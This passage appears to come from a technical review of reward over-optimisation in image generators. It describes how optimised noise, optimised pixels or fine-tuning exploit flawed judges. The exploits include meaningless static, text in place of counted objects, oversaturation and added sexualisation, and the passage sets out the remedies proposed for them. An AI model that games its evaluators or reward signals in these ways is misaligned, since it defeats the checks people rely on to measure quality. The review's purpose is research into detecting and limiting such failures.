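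Asking the same model a different question did not expose the problem. After the optimisation, the model's rating of its own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and its free-form answers became more positive. In another test, models chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, one of which always led to an optimised image. Over 100 rounds, three models picked that option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, against 25% by chance. Performance on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding did not drop meaningfully while the images were present.

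The Center for AI Safety takes the agreement between these measures as evidence that they reflect one underlying trait. But they may also agree because all the answers depend on the same network's processing of the image. If that network processes static as it would a picture of kittens, every later answer can shift in the same direction. When one vision-language model is the judge, its separate grades for accuracy, beauty and originality are therefore not three independent checks.

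*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that an image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another. This is less alarming than the results for image classifiers, where an image made to mislead one network often misleads others as well. If the pattern holds more widely, a held-out judge from a different model family would easily catch this extreme kind of overfitting. It would help less with faults that many judges share, such as a bias towards saturated colours.

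The Center also optimised text for the same stated preference. Text consists of separate words, so a program can't adjust it by tiny amounts as it can with pixels, and the researchers used reinforcement learning instead. One result was a readable list of pleasant things, including sunlight through leaves, just-baked bread and good friends. Only the images, whose pixel values could be adjusted freely, became meaningless to people.

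### Gradient ascent through a generator

A generator prevents most static, but gradient ascent on the noise can still break the picture. Tang, Peng and colleagues call this a critical issue for their method, DNO, in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024). They counter it by penalising noise that would be improbable as a random draw.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested DNO with that penalty switched on. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 prompts, each for a single animal, and optimised every picture for 50 rounds. The sampler added fresh noise at each of its 100 steps, and DNO could adjust all of this noise as well as the initial array. In total, it could adjust about 1.6 million numbers, roughly twice the number of pixel values in the finished picture.

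The pictures drifted towards saturated colours, high contrast, strange textures and missing detail. With the aesthetic predictor as the judge and "a fly" as the subject, DNO produced a high-scoring picture that didn't show a fly. With PickScore and HPSv2 as judges, the example pictures also became oversaturated and lost detail over the 50 rounds.

Two artificial judges made the failure obvious. When the judge gave higher scores to darker pictures, DNO produced almost completely black ones and lost the white cat that the prompt asked for. When the judge gave higher scores to brighter pictures, DNO produced a nearly all-white picture from a prompt for a black animal. A third test rewarded small compressed files, and pictures of a blue pig and a yellow rabbit faded until they were almost blank.

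The table gives average scores for the animal prompts. Each score comes from a separate set of runs that optimised for that score. MIRA is the remedy Zhai and colleagues propose.

| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.37 | 20.39 | 0.278 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Random search, 50 pictures | 6.11 | 21.37 | 0.321 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 25.57 | 0.287 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
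| MIRA | 5.65 | 21.16 | 0.285 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

DNO raised the aesthetic score by 3.7 points, five times as much as random search did, and PickScore by 5.2. PickScore's formula implies that people would prefer the optimised image in more than 99% of comparisons after a gain that large, which seems unlikely given the damage in the examples. But the HPSv2 score hardly moved under DNO and rose more under random search. Gradient ascent therefore doesn't always raise a score much, and an image can be damaged even when its score stays low.

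OpenAI's GPT-4o compared pictures that DNO had optimised for the aesthetic score with ordinary ones from the same generator. It preferred DNO's picture for 19 of the 45 prompts. If the two were equally good, a result at least this far from an even split would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so this doesn't establish that DNO made the pictures worse overall. GPT-4o's instructions also told it to avoid vivid colours, extreme sharpening and unnatural light, which are typical faults of DNO's pictures. But DNO had raised the aesthetic score by 3.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a gain that large ought to have led GPT-4o to prefer its pictures for a large majority of the prompts.

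### Why a small change in the noise can change the picture a lot

Zhai and colleagues argue that penalising the distance between the optimised noise and the starting noise is not a reliable safeguard, and they show pairs of almost identical noises that give markedly different pictures. This seems at first to conflict with Song and colleagues' observation that pictures change gradually when moving from one noise to another. Hill-climbing depends on such gradual change.

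Both can be true because steps of the same length in noise space can change the picture by different amounts, depending on their direction. If one direction among SDXL's 65,536 noise numbers changes the picture far more than the rest, a random step typically has only 1/256 of its length along that direction. Gradient ascent can put the whole step there if that raises the judge's score. A distance penalty is the same for two steps of equal length, but the gradient step moves 256 times as far along that direction.

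Zhai and colleagues support their claim with a simplified sampler in which every step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise of variance σ²:

next value = θ × current value + fresh noise

Two starting values that differ by D lead, after T steps, to average results that differ by θ^T × D. If θ is above 1, this gap grows with every step. The fresh noise grows as well and partly hides the gap. The divergence between the two sets of possible results is

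D² × θ^(2T) × (θ² − 1) / (2σ² × (θ^(2T) − 1))

For θ = 1.2, σ = 1 and a long run, this settles at 0.22 × D². For θ = 10 it is about 50 × D². No single limit on D therefore works for every generator, because θ could be arbitrarily large. For any given θ, the divergence stays below a fixed multiple of D², but the toy sampler doesn't show how large that multiple is in Stable Diffusion. The pairs of pictures are better evidence of its size than the proof is.

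Checking the length of the noise doesn't solve the problem either, because an array of the right length can still produce a bad picture. More elaborate tests can catch visible patterns in the noise, but an optimiser can still exploit a pattern they don't cover.

### MIRA: penalising changes in the pictures

Zhai and colleagues instead penalise changes in the pictures that the noise produces. Ideally, the penalty would be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pictures the generator makes from the optimised noise and those it makes from the original noise. Nobody can compute that for real images, so they use the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is at least as large because each path includes its final picture. They then approximate the path divergence with a quantity that the generator computes anyway.

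At every sampling step, the generator estimates how to change the noisy image to make it more probable. This estimate, the pull, is the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its size adjusted. The procedure is:

1. Draw a starting noise z₀ and generate a picture from it. At each sampling step, square the length of the pull and multiply it by σ², the noise variance for that step. Call the sum S₀.
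2. Begin the search at z = z₀.
3. Generate a picture from z, score it with the judge, and compute the same sum, S, for the new path.
4. Calculate loss = −score + β × (S₀ − S).
5. Move z a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 3. Stop after 50 rounds.

β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is too small, the picture breaks as before, and when it is too large, the score barely rises. The best setting depends on the judge, and the team used 0.2 for the aesthetic predictor, 0.5 for PickScore and HPSv2, and 1 for brightness.

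The printed steps don't quite match the derivation. S₀ is fixed after step 1, so it changes the loss but not its derivative, and the search would make the same moves without it. No other term in the loss depends on the original picture. In effect, the search maximises the judge's score plus β × S, which rewards paths on which the generator makes strong corrections. S₀ − S can also fall below zero, which a true divergence can't. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they measured to limited samples, and leave open how closely the approximation matches the real divergence.

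In a study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons when both methods optimised the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 56% on SDXL with HPSv2 as the judge. MIRA's pictures also stayed closer to the generator's usual output. On CMMD, a measure of distance between two sets of images, they were 0.06 from a batch of 900 ordinary pictures, compared with 0.28 for DNO's. In the test with compressed files, a version of MIRA that learns from comparisons kept the pig and the rabbit recognisable while the files shrank.

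Much of this safety comes from optimising less. MIRA raised the aesthetic score by 0.28, which is 8% of DNO's gain and less than half the gain from random search with 50 pictures. Random search was also faster, taking 1.6 minutes per prompt compared with MIRA's 5. When Zhai and colleagues gave the two methods equal time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA for 24 of the 45 prompts, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DAS, a particle method, for only 17 prompts.

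A fairer test of the penalty would stop DNO when its score reaches MIRA's and compare the pictures at that point. The head-to-head comparisons use the results of the full optimisation, so they can't separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of stopping sooner. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early also makes the pictures fit the prompt better but leaves them with a lower score.

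MIRA's advantage over random search is strongest when the goal is a brighter or darker picture. It achieved 87% of DNO's gain in brightness, while random search achieved 21%, and GPT-4o preferred MIRA's pictures to those of random search for about 80% of the prompts in the equal-time test. Very bright pictures are rare in the generator's normal output, so drawing 50 at random seldom finds one. Gradient ascent can reach one, but a good penalty then matters because the search has moved outside that normal output. For ordinary improvements in looks, random search reached a higher score with less computing and needed no penalty.

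### Restricting the search to coarse noise

Spectral Evolution Search needs no penalty, according to Ye and colleagues, because freezing the fine noise prevents the artifacts that DNO exploits. This is somewhat at odds with their finding that fine noise hardly affects the picture. The pixel experiments suggest that both can be true, because a judge can respond strongly to many small, coordinated changes that a person would barely notice. Gradient ascent is good at coordinating such changes. A random change to the fine noise is uncoordinated, so it has little effect on the picture and probably little on the score.

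But most of the failures that Zhai and colleagues report, such as black, white or oversaturated pictures, affect broad areas of light and colour, which the coarse noise controls. Freezing the fine noise should therefore do little against a judge that gives dark or garish pictures high scores, though it should help against disturbed textures. Searching only a few values, without derivatives, probably offers more general protection, because both restrictions make extreme pictures harder to reach.

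### ReNO: several weak restraints at once

*ReNO* shows that gradient ascent doesn't have to ruin the picture. The paper says it doesn't aim to find the best-scoring noise, because that noise would probably exploit the judge. It penalises the noise's length, caps each derivative, limits the ascent to 50 steps and uses four judges.

In a test much like the darkness experiment, they rewarded one colour channel and penalised the other two. The car changed colour first, then the background began to change, but the picture never became a plain red or blue rectangle. Ten steps were enough for a satisfactory result.

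DNO also ran for 50 rounds, so we can't judge how hard a search has pushed from the number of rounds alone. ReNO's generators make a picture in a single step, which leaves only the initial noise to adjust. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture from SD-Turbo, that noise consists of 16,384 numbers, about a hundredth of what DNO could change in the MIRA experiments. The length penalty is a weak safeguard by itself, so ReNO's success probably comes more from the other restraints and the generator.

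Using four judges together avoided the drop in aesthetic score that occurred with CLIPScore or ImageReward alone. With CLIPScore as the only judge, SD-Turbo's colour accuracy on T2I-CompBench rose from 0.55 to 0.66, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.48. ImageReward alone raised colour accuracy to 0.77 and lowered the aesthetic score slightly. All four judges together raised colour accuracy to 0.78 and the aesthetic score to 5.70, although the aesthetic predictor was not among the four.

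Measures not used in the search also improved. On GenEval, which checks objects with a detector, ReNO raised the score of the fast generator FLUX-schnell from 0.64 to 0.72, above the 0.68 of FLUX.1-dev. Crowd workers preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO to those without it in 77% of comparisons. These results are strong for a gradient method because they include both human choices and checks of content.

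In a direct comparison on SDXL-Turbo, people chose MIRA over ReNO 63% of the time. The test used 50 prompts and optimised for HPSv2, so it doesn't settle how MIRA would compare with ReNO when ReNO uses its full mix of judges.

### How often an ordinary search would meet these failures

One picture of static with a top score proves that a high score doesn't guarantee a good picture. It doesn't show how often a normal search would go wrong, because the researchers chose conditions that provoke failure. For example, they asked for a black animal and scored the image only on brightness, which nobody would do in practice. Simple animal prompts make the damage easy to see, but they leave out the crowded scenes and long descriptions that people often request.

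Pixel experiments are especially far from an ordinary search, because a text-to-image generator would hardly ever produce the tuned static that the Center for AI Safety made. Random search is therefore very unlikely to find it. The result matters directly when an optimiser edits pixels, but for a search over noise it is mainly a warning about trusting one model's scores.

The random searches in the MIRA experiments are closer to normal use. When the aesthetic predictor was used to choose from 50 candidates, GPT-4o preferred the chosen picture to an ordinary one for 25 of the 45 prompts. This result shows neither a collapse nor a clear improvement.

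To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to run an ordinary search on typical prompts and have people inspect a random sample of the winning pictures. If 100 sampled pictures contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a search that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in a sample that size.

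## Experiments that train the generator against the judge

Training uses the judge's scores to change the generator's weights, so a mistake by the judge can affect every later picture instead of only the one a search returns. Training runs also tend to score far more pictures than a search, often tens of thousands, so they show how over-optimisation develops.

### From scores to weights

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat every sampling step as a decision. Their method, DDPO, works as follows:

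1. Generate a batch of pictures, 256 in their experiments, adding fresh noise at each step.
2. Score each picture and compare it with the running average for its prompt.
3. Adjust the weights so that the steps behind above-average pictures become more probable and the steps behind below-average ones become less so.
4. Return to step 1 with the changed generator.

In symbols, the weights move in the direction

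average of [score × sum over steps of ∇ log p(next image, given current image and prompt)]

Here p is the probability of the step the sampler took, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights, and the score is relative to the prompt's average. The method needs only the score, so it works with any judge.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which follows the judge's gradient as gradient ascent on the noise does, but updates the generator's weights instead of the noise. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Backpropagating through only the last sampling step made the most efficient use of compute, apparently because the gradient grew uncontrollably when carried back through more steps.

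Training a generator on a few prompts also improves its images for other prompts. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts with 45 animals and three activities, and the pictures also improved for new animals and for a new activity, taking an exam. The original generator had no success with "a dolphin riding a bike", so random search would have had no good picture to choose. Training improved the results for that prompt too, because the generator applied what it had learned from easier prompts.

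Side effects spread in the same way. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although nobody had asked for this. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data showed animals doing such things mostly in cartoons, or that the judge recognised simple drawings more easily. Clark and colleagues' generator learned to draw "a raccoon washing dishes" almost every time, up from less than half the time, but it also produced elaborate pictures when the prompt called for a simpler style.

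### What early training runs did to the pictures

When Black and colleagues rewarded the generator for images with large compressed files, it ended up producing noise with no recognisable content. In another run, they asked for a given number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the score measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas" above them.

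Clark and colleagues deliberately caused a similar failure. They trained a generator to make pictures of other animals, such as mice, that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes and acquired cat-like textures. When they used the aesthetic predictor as the judge, the generator's pictures first improved and then became nearly identical.

Black and colleagues also trained one generator on four prompts with ImageReward and tracked the aesthetic score as a held-out judge. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score started to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, or about 6,250 per prompt if the four came up equally often. They considered the damage mild, and the pictures still looked good at 20,000. The generator was over-optimised for one prompt but not for the others, so any single stopping point would have been a compromise.

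### Penalties for leaving the original generator

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the trained generator moves away from the original:

goal = average score − β × divergence from the original

β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, it would multiply each picture's original probability by an amount proportional to e^(score/β). With β = 1, a picture that scores 3 points more than another becomes about 20 times likelier relative to it. With β = 0.5, it becomes about 400 times likelier. This factor is the same whether the 3 points reflect a better picture or an error by the judge, so the penalty limits the damage without removing its cause.

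The penalty also holds back improvement when the original generator rarely makes high-scoring pictures. *MIRO* (2025) shows that the penalty and the score then pull the weights in opposite directions. With β = 1 and a lead of 2 points, a picture that the original makes once in a million attempts would become only about seven times as common. This would do little harm if the generator already draws cyclists well, but it could keep the generator from ever drawing the dolphin on a bike.

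The evidence on penalties is mixed. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a method called DPOK gave better results with a penalty than without one. But Black and colleagues used no penalty and got higher scores than those reported for DPOK, both on ImageReward and on the aesthetic predictor, which hadn't guided the training. The two methods differed in other settings too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

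*Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) reports that divergence accompanied over-optimisation in a generator that draws an object from several viewpoints. The paper rescales the divergence penalty so that it also works early in training, when divergence is still small.

Stopping early is simpler. Black and colleagues picked by eye the last saved version before the pictures deteriorated, and cited Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a penalty may achieve no more than this. Clark and colleagues tried both remedies and found a third more effective. They had trained only a small add-on to the original weights, so they could scale it down afterwards:

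weights = original weights + α × add-on

Setting α = 1 applies the full effect of training, and setting α = 0 restores the original generator. A user can therefore choose the strength after training, but lowering α weakens the wanted changes along with the unwanted ones. Someone also has to look at the images to choose α.

### Adjusting scores for the judge's confidence

Another approach is to improve the score itself. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, found that trained generators left out objects, added unrequested ones and got numbers wrong. Their remedy, TextNorm, checks whether a picture fits its prompt better than it fits similar prompts with a different meaning:

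adjusted score = e^(s₀/τ) / (e^(s₀/τ) + sum of e^(sᵢ/τ))

Here s₀ is the judge's score for the real prompt, each sᵢ is its score for an alternative prompt, and τ controls how strongly differences between scores count. ImageReward scored one picture 0.38 for "a deer and an orange" but 1.10 for "a deer" alone. With τ = 1 and the four alternatives that Kim and colleagues list, the adjusted score is 0.20, the same as if all five descriptions fit the picture equally well. The judge's scores therefore seem to be weak evidence that the picture showed both things.

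The alternative prompts have to be close to the real one. Kim and colleagues measured how often a picture that people called a good match outscored one they called a bad match. With PickScore, this happened 76% of the time. Adjusting the score with alternatives written by a language model raised the rate to 78%, while random alternatives lowered it to 64%. Combining the adjusted scores of PickScore and ImageReward raised the rate to 82%, so adding the second judge helped more than the adjustment did. For some kinds of prompt, the team also subtracted a penalty when the two judges disagreed.

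The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 in two ways and asked people to compare the results on 30 prompts. The milder method trained the generator on the 10 highest-scoring of 100 pictures per prompt. With this method, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on fit to the prompt as it lost, and image quality was similar. With DDPO, the second method, TextNorm's advantage on fit was even larger, but the pictures looked worse.

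Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on ratings that mainly concerned how well images fit their prompts, so the stronger optimiser improved fit while reducing quality. The human comparison also tested a combination of two judges against each judge alone, so TextNorm's wins don't show how much the confidence adjustment contributed by itself.

### Four training runs with Janus-Pro

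Hong and colleagues compared different judges more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds pictures from a sequence of discrete codes instead of noise. Each run took about 3,000 steps. One run used HPS, another used the object detector Grounding DINO, a third used a vision-language model trained to check whether a picture matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector.

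Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for objects and fit to the prompt. The colours became vivid and oversaturated, and the measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the prompt-match judge raised the score being trained on but lowered the HPS and aesthetic scores, and the pictures became simpler, less varied and less realistic. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but HPS dominated the training and the colours stayed unnatural. PickScore and the scores from two broader judges did not improve consistently in any run.

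All four runs produced distorted shapes, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the judges hadn't prevented this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible flaws. When measuring accuracy, they counted a tie as half right.

| Judge | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
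|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (fit and quality) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

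The low accuracies have different causes. HPS did no better than chance, while MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed picture higher more often than chance would easily explain. The detector was right in 46 of the 59 pairs (78%) where its scores differed, but it usually gave both pictures the same score, because it still detects a misshapen handbag as a handbag. In training, a tie gives the generator no signal to avoid the flaw.

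### A judge for distorted shapes

ArtifactReward, the judge that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap, needed only about 200 labelled pictures. They kept the weights of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fixed and improved the question they asked it:

1. Ask whether each labelled picture contains unrealistic artefacts.
2. Collect the wrong answers.
3. Have a language model work out what went wrong and rewrite the question.
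4. Keep the versions that best predict the labels, and return to step 1.

The final question mentions faults such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The 80% in the paired test is a fair measure only if the test pairs did not include pictures used to write the question. Adding the new judge to training is a stronger test. GPT-4o graded the resulting pictures on WISE, a benchmark with prompts such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce a picture of mooncakes. Showing the right thing counts for 70% of the overall grade, realism for 20% and beauty for 10%. The table covers the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

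| Judge used in training | Small: realism | Small: overall | Large: realism | Large: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Prompt-match | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Prompt-match + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
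| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every run. It lowered the beauty grade in some, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 when the small model trained on HPS. These drops may simply reflect less exaggerated colour. Using several judges doesn't fix a fault that none of them detects, and adding ArtifactReward to a recipe that already used four raised the small model's realism from 0.49 to 0.56.

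Training on the older judges also had some benefit. According to GPT-4o, every run made the small model's pictures more realistic than before training, despite the distortions. The clearest over-optimisation was in the large model trained on HPS, whose realism and overall grades both fell below their starting values. The large model had started out much more realistic, so its realism grade had more room to fall.

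On a second benchmark, which uses two trained graders, ArtifactReward's gains were smaller. Both benchmarks rely on models, not people, to grade the pictures.

ArtifactReward is an imperfect judge too. It failed to favour the clean picture in about a fifth of the pairs, and the generator could learn to exploit those errors in a longer run. It may also miss kinds of damage that its examples didn't include. A blank picture has no artefacts, so training still needs another judge to check the content.

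### A separate target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* traces reward hacking partly to differences between prompts. A good picture of a festival might reach a score of 0.9, while the best honest picture of a plain kettle reaches only 0.6. If training pushes both towards 0.9, the kettle can get there only by exploiting the judge. The paper criticises methods that minimise

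loss = C − weighted sum of the judges' scores

where C is the same for every prompt. This formula doesn't quite support the diagnosis, because a constant has no effect on the derivative, so changing C would change nothing in training. The loss simply rewards higher scores without limit. The paper's proof also asserts that quality falls once a score passes the prompt's honest maximum, without deriving it. The practical point survives, since a target that the generator can reach honestly gives training a place to stop.

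The method sets such targets from real pictures:

1. Generate 50 pictures per prompt and score them with four judges: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP.
2. Keep the Pareto front, meaning every picture that no other picture equals or beats on all four scores while beating it on at least one.
3. Train the generator to move the scores of its weaker pictures towards the front. Optimal transport pairs current scores with target scores so that the total squared distance is as small as possible.
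4. Every 100 steps, ask GPT-4o to look for damage. If it finds any, drop the judge responsible and go back to an earlier version of the generator.
5. Once the remaining judges are stable, build new fronts from the pictures the generator now makes.

For example, suppose two judges give picture A scores of 0.9 and 0.3, B 0.6 and 0.7, and C 0.5 and 0.6. B beats C on both scores, so C is off the front. A and B stay on it because each beats the other on one score.

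The early targets are scores that a random search over 50 pictures could find, so the generator learns to reach them in one attempt. Later fronts can keep rising, and safety then depends more on the remaining judges.

GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200, after oversaturated colours and vertical stripes appeared, and CLIP at step 600, after textures became blocky. These two also predicted human choices least accurately, at 73% and 60%, compared with about 88% for ICT and HP. This fits the paper's assumption that weaker judges are easier to exploit, but one run with four judges isn't much evidence.

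Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo in 76% of comparisons and to ordinary training on a weighted sum of all four judges in 80%. They preferred it to training on HP alone in only 61%, so a good choice of judge may account for much of the benefit. Conflicts between judges also remained. Only 17% of the pictures beat the original on all four scores, compared with 14% for the best alternative.

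### Does leaving the weights alone make search safer?

Unlike training, search leaves the generator unchanged, so a user who gets a bad picture can discard it and try another judge. Random search is also limited to pictures the original generator would make anyway. But training can be undone if developers keep the original weights, and an add-on like Clark and colleagues' can be switched off.

Optimizing against a judge can make individual pictures worse even when the generator's weights are fixed. Kim and colleagues ran random searches over 16, 64 and 256 pictures, and when they used BLIP-2, a poor judge, to choose, the larger searches produced worse pictures. ImageReward was a better judge but sometimes selected pictures in which the objects were only partly visible. The DNO experiments showed that gradient ascent on the noise can do even more damage.

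If a service searches on every request, the judge's biases also reach all the service's users, much as they would through a generator trained against the judge. A developer can test either system before release, but a user who later increases the search budget applies more optimisation than the developer tested.

Clark and colleagues found that training with DRaFT reached a higher HPSv2 score than random search over 16 pictures or DOODL, the gradient search over noise. HPSv2 also guided the training, so the result shows that training can raise a score further than search, but it doesn't show that the pictures are better. To compare the safety of the two approaches, researchers would have to bring a search and a training run to the same score and ask people which pictures they prefer.

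## Tests of the judges themselves

A judge's errors are easiest to study before a search exploits them. Researchers can run the judge on pairs of pictures that people have compared and count how often the picture people preferred gets the higher score. They can also alter one feature, such as a person's apparent race, and check whether the score changes.

### How often judges agree with people

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, built a deliberately hard test from pairs of pictures by recent generators, on which guessing would score 50%. Nine vision-language models compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair, and the team dropped about half of these because the annotators disagreed or had no clear preference. On the 1,000 pairs left, the annotators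 agreed with one another 95% of the time.

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | general vision-language model | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | general vision-language model | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | general vision-language model | 64.1% |
| HPSv3 | trained on human choices | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward | trained on human choices | 59.8% |
| PickScore | trained on human choices | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | trained on human choices | 54.7% |
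| ImageReward | trained on human choices | 54.0% |
| CLIPScore | image-text matching | 51.0% |

ImageReward and CLIPScore, which guided many of the searches in the benchmark experiments, did little better than guessing. These figures understate how well judges do on an ordinary batch, because the test leaves out easy pairs. Su and colleagues measured ImageReward's accuracy at 65% on its own test set. The filter may also have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points relative to Gemini 3 Pro's, since GPT-5 was one of the nine models used to identify the pairs that were too easy.

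A search compares pictures from a single generator, and such pairs are harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 71.0% and 59.1%, respectively. Two pictures from one generator tend to share its strengths and faults, so their quality often differs less plainly than that of pictures from different generators.

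*GenArena* (2026) reports that a vision-language model agrees with people more often when it compares two pictures than when it scores each one separately. Hill-climbing can use such comparisons directly, whereas a random search over 96 pictures would need a knockout tournament of 95 comparisons.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of image. *PosterReward* (2026) reports that most existing judges scored between 40% and 53% on a hard set of posters, while a judge trained specifically for posters reached 86.5%.

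### Why average accuracy says little about the winners

A search returns the picture with the highest score, so the judge's accuracy matters most among the top few candidates. Accuracy is usually lower there, even if all the judge's errors are random. Take the bell-curve model again, in which quality and error vary equally. If two pictures' scores differ by some gap, then

P(higher-scoring picture is better) = Φ(gap / 2)

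where Φ is the bell-curve share used earlier. Two random pictures differ by 1.6 points on average, and the judge's accuracy on such pairs is the 75% given before. The top two of 96 pictures differ by only about 0.5 points, and the judge ranks about 60% of those pairs correctly.

Rare systematic errors do more harm but barely affect average accuracy. If 1% of a generator's pictures have a flaw that always earns a top score, only about 2% of random pairs include a flawed picture, so the flaw can lower measured accuracy by at most about 2 points. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring of 96 pictures would return a flawed one 62% of the time.

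*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested how judges grade pictures that another judge has selected. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters chose the best of 16 pictures for each prompt. The comparison group was single, unselected pictures from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning. People labelled the pictures in both groups as correct or wrong in two separate checks, and other judges graded the same pictures. In the two checks, one of these judges passed 32% and 36% of the selected pictures that people had called wrong, but only 18% and 10% of the wrong pictures from the trained generator.

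Selection would produce this pattern. A wrong picture is selected only if the first judge scores it highly, so the errors in selected pictures tend to be ones that judge misses. Other judges miss some of the same errors. Training may also have changed the kinds of mistakes the generator makes, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

### Apparent race, gender and sexualisation

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used ReNO's gradient ascent to test how optimising against common judges changes pictures of people. They optimised the noise of three fast generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) against PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. As a control, they also optimised against Incompression, a formula that rewards fine detail and is not learned from data.

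The test for sexualisation used prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", varying the race and gender. A separate classifier checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimisation. Optimising against PickScore increased the share of pictures flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase was 25 points, with PixArt-α. The proportion of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In the published examples, optimisation removed clothing and added sexual poses and nudity that were not in the prompts.

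A second experiment used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". The researchers searched for starting noises that produced people of a particular apparent race and gender, then optimised from there. The table shows, for each starting label, how many pictures a classifier labelled White after optimisation.

| Judge | Started Asian | Started Black | Started Latino | Started White |
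|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93% | 86% | 88% | 99% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 80% | 64% | 97% |
| CLIP | 40% | 33% | 36% | 87% |
| PickScore | 31% | 8% | 24% | 78% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 16% | 6% | 38% | 64% |
| Incompression (control) | 15% | 10% | 33% | 90% |

ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the apparent women into apparent men, and CLIP more than 26%.

The control matters because some pictures change whatever the program optimises. The starting noises were unusual, and almost any movement away from them may make the generator return to its default person. Averaged over the three non-White groups, optimising for Incompression changed the person to White in 20% of pictures, about the same as for PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. The figures were 89% for HPS, 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, so these three have a clear effect of their own. When the researchers minimised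 the HPS score instead, only about a quarter of the pictures became White, which shows that the direction of the search matters as well as its length.

The race labels are a weak point because the classifier assigned them by comparing each picture's CLIP features with those of photographs of people who had reported their own race. Optimising against CLIP, or against HPS, which builds on it, could therefore change the classifier's label more than it changes the person's appearance. This objection applies less to the ImageReward result, because ImageReward builds on BLIP.

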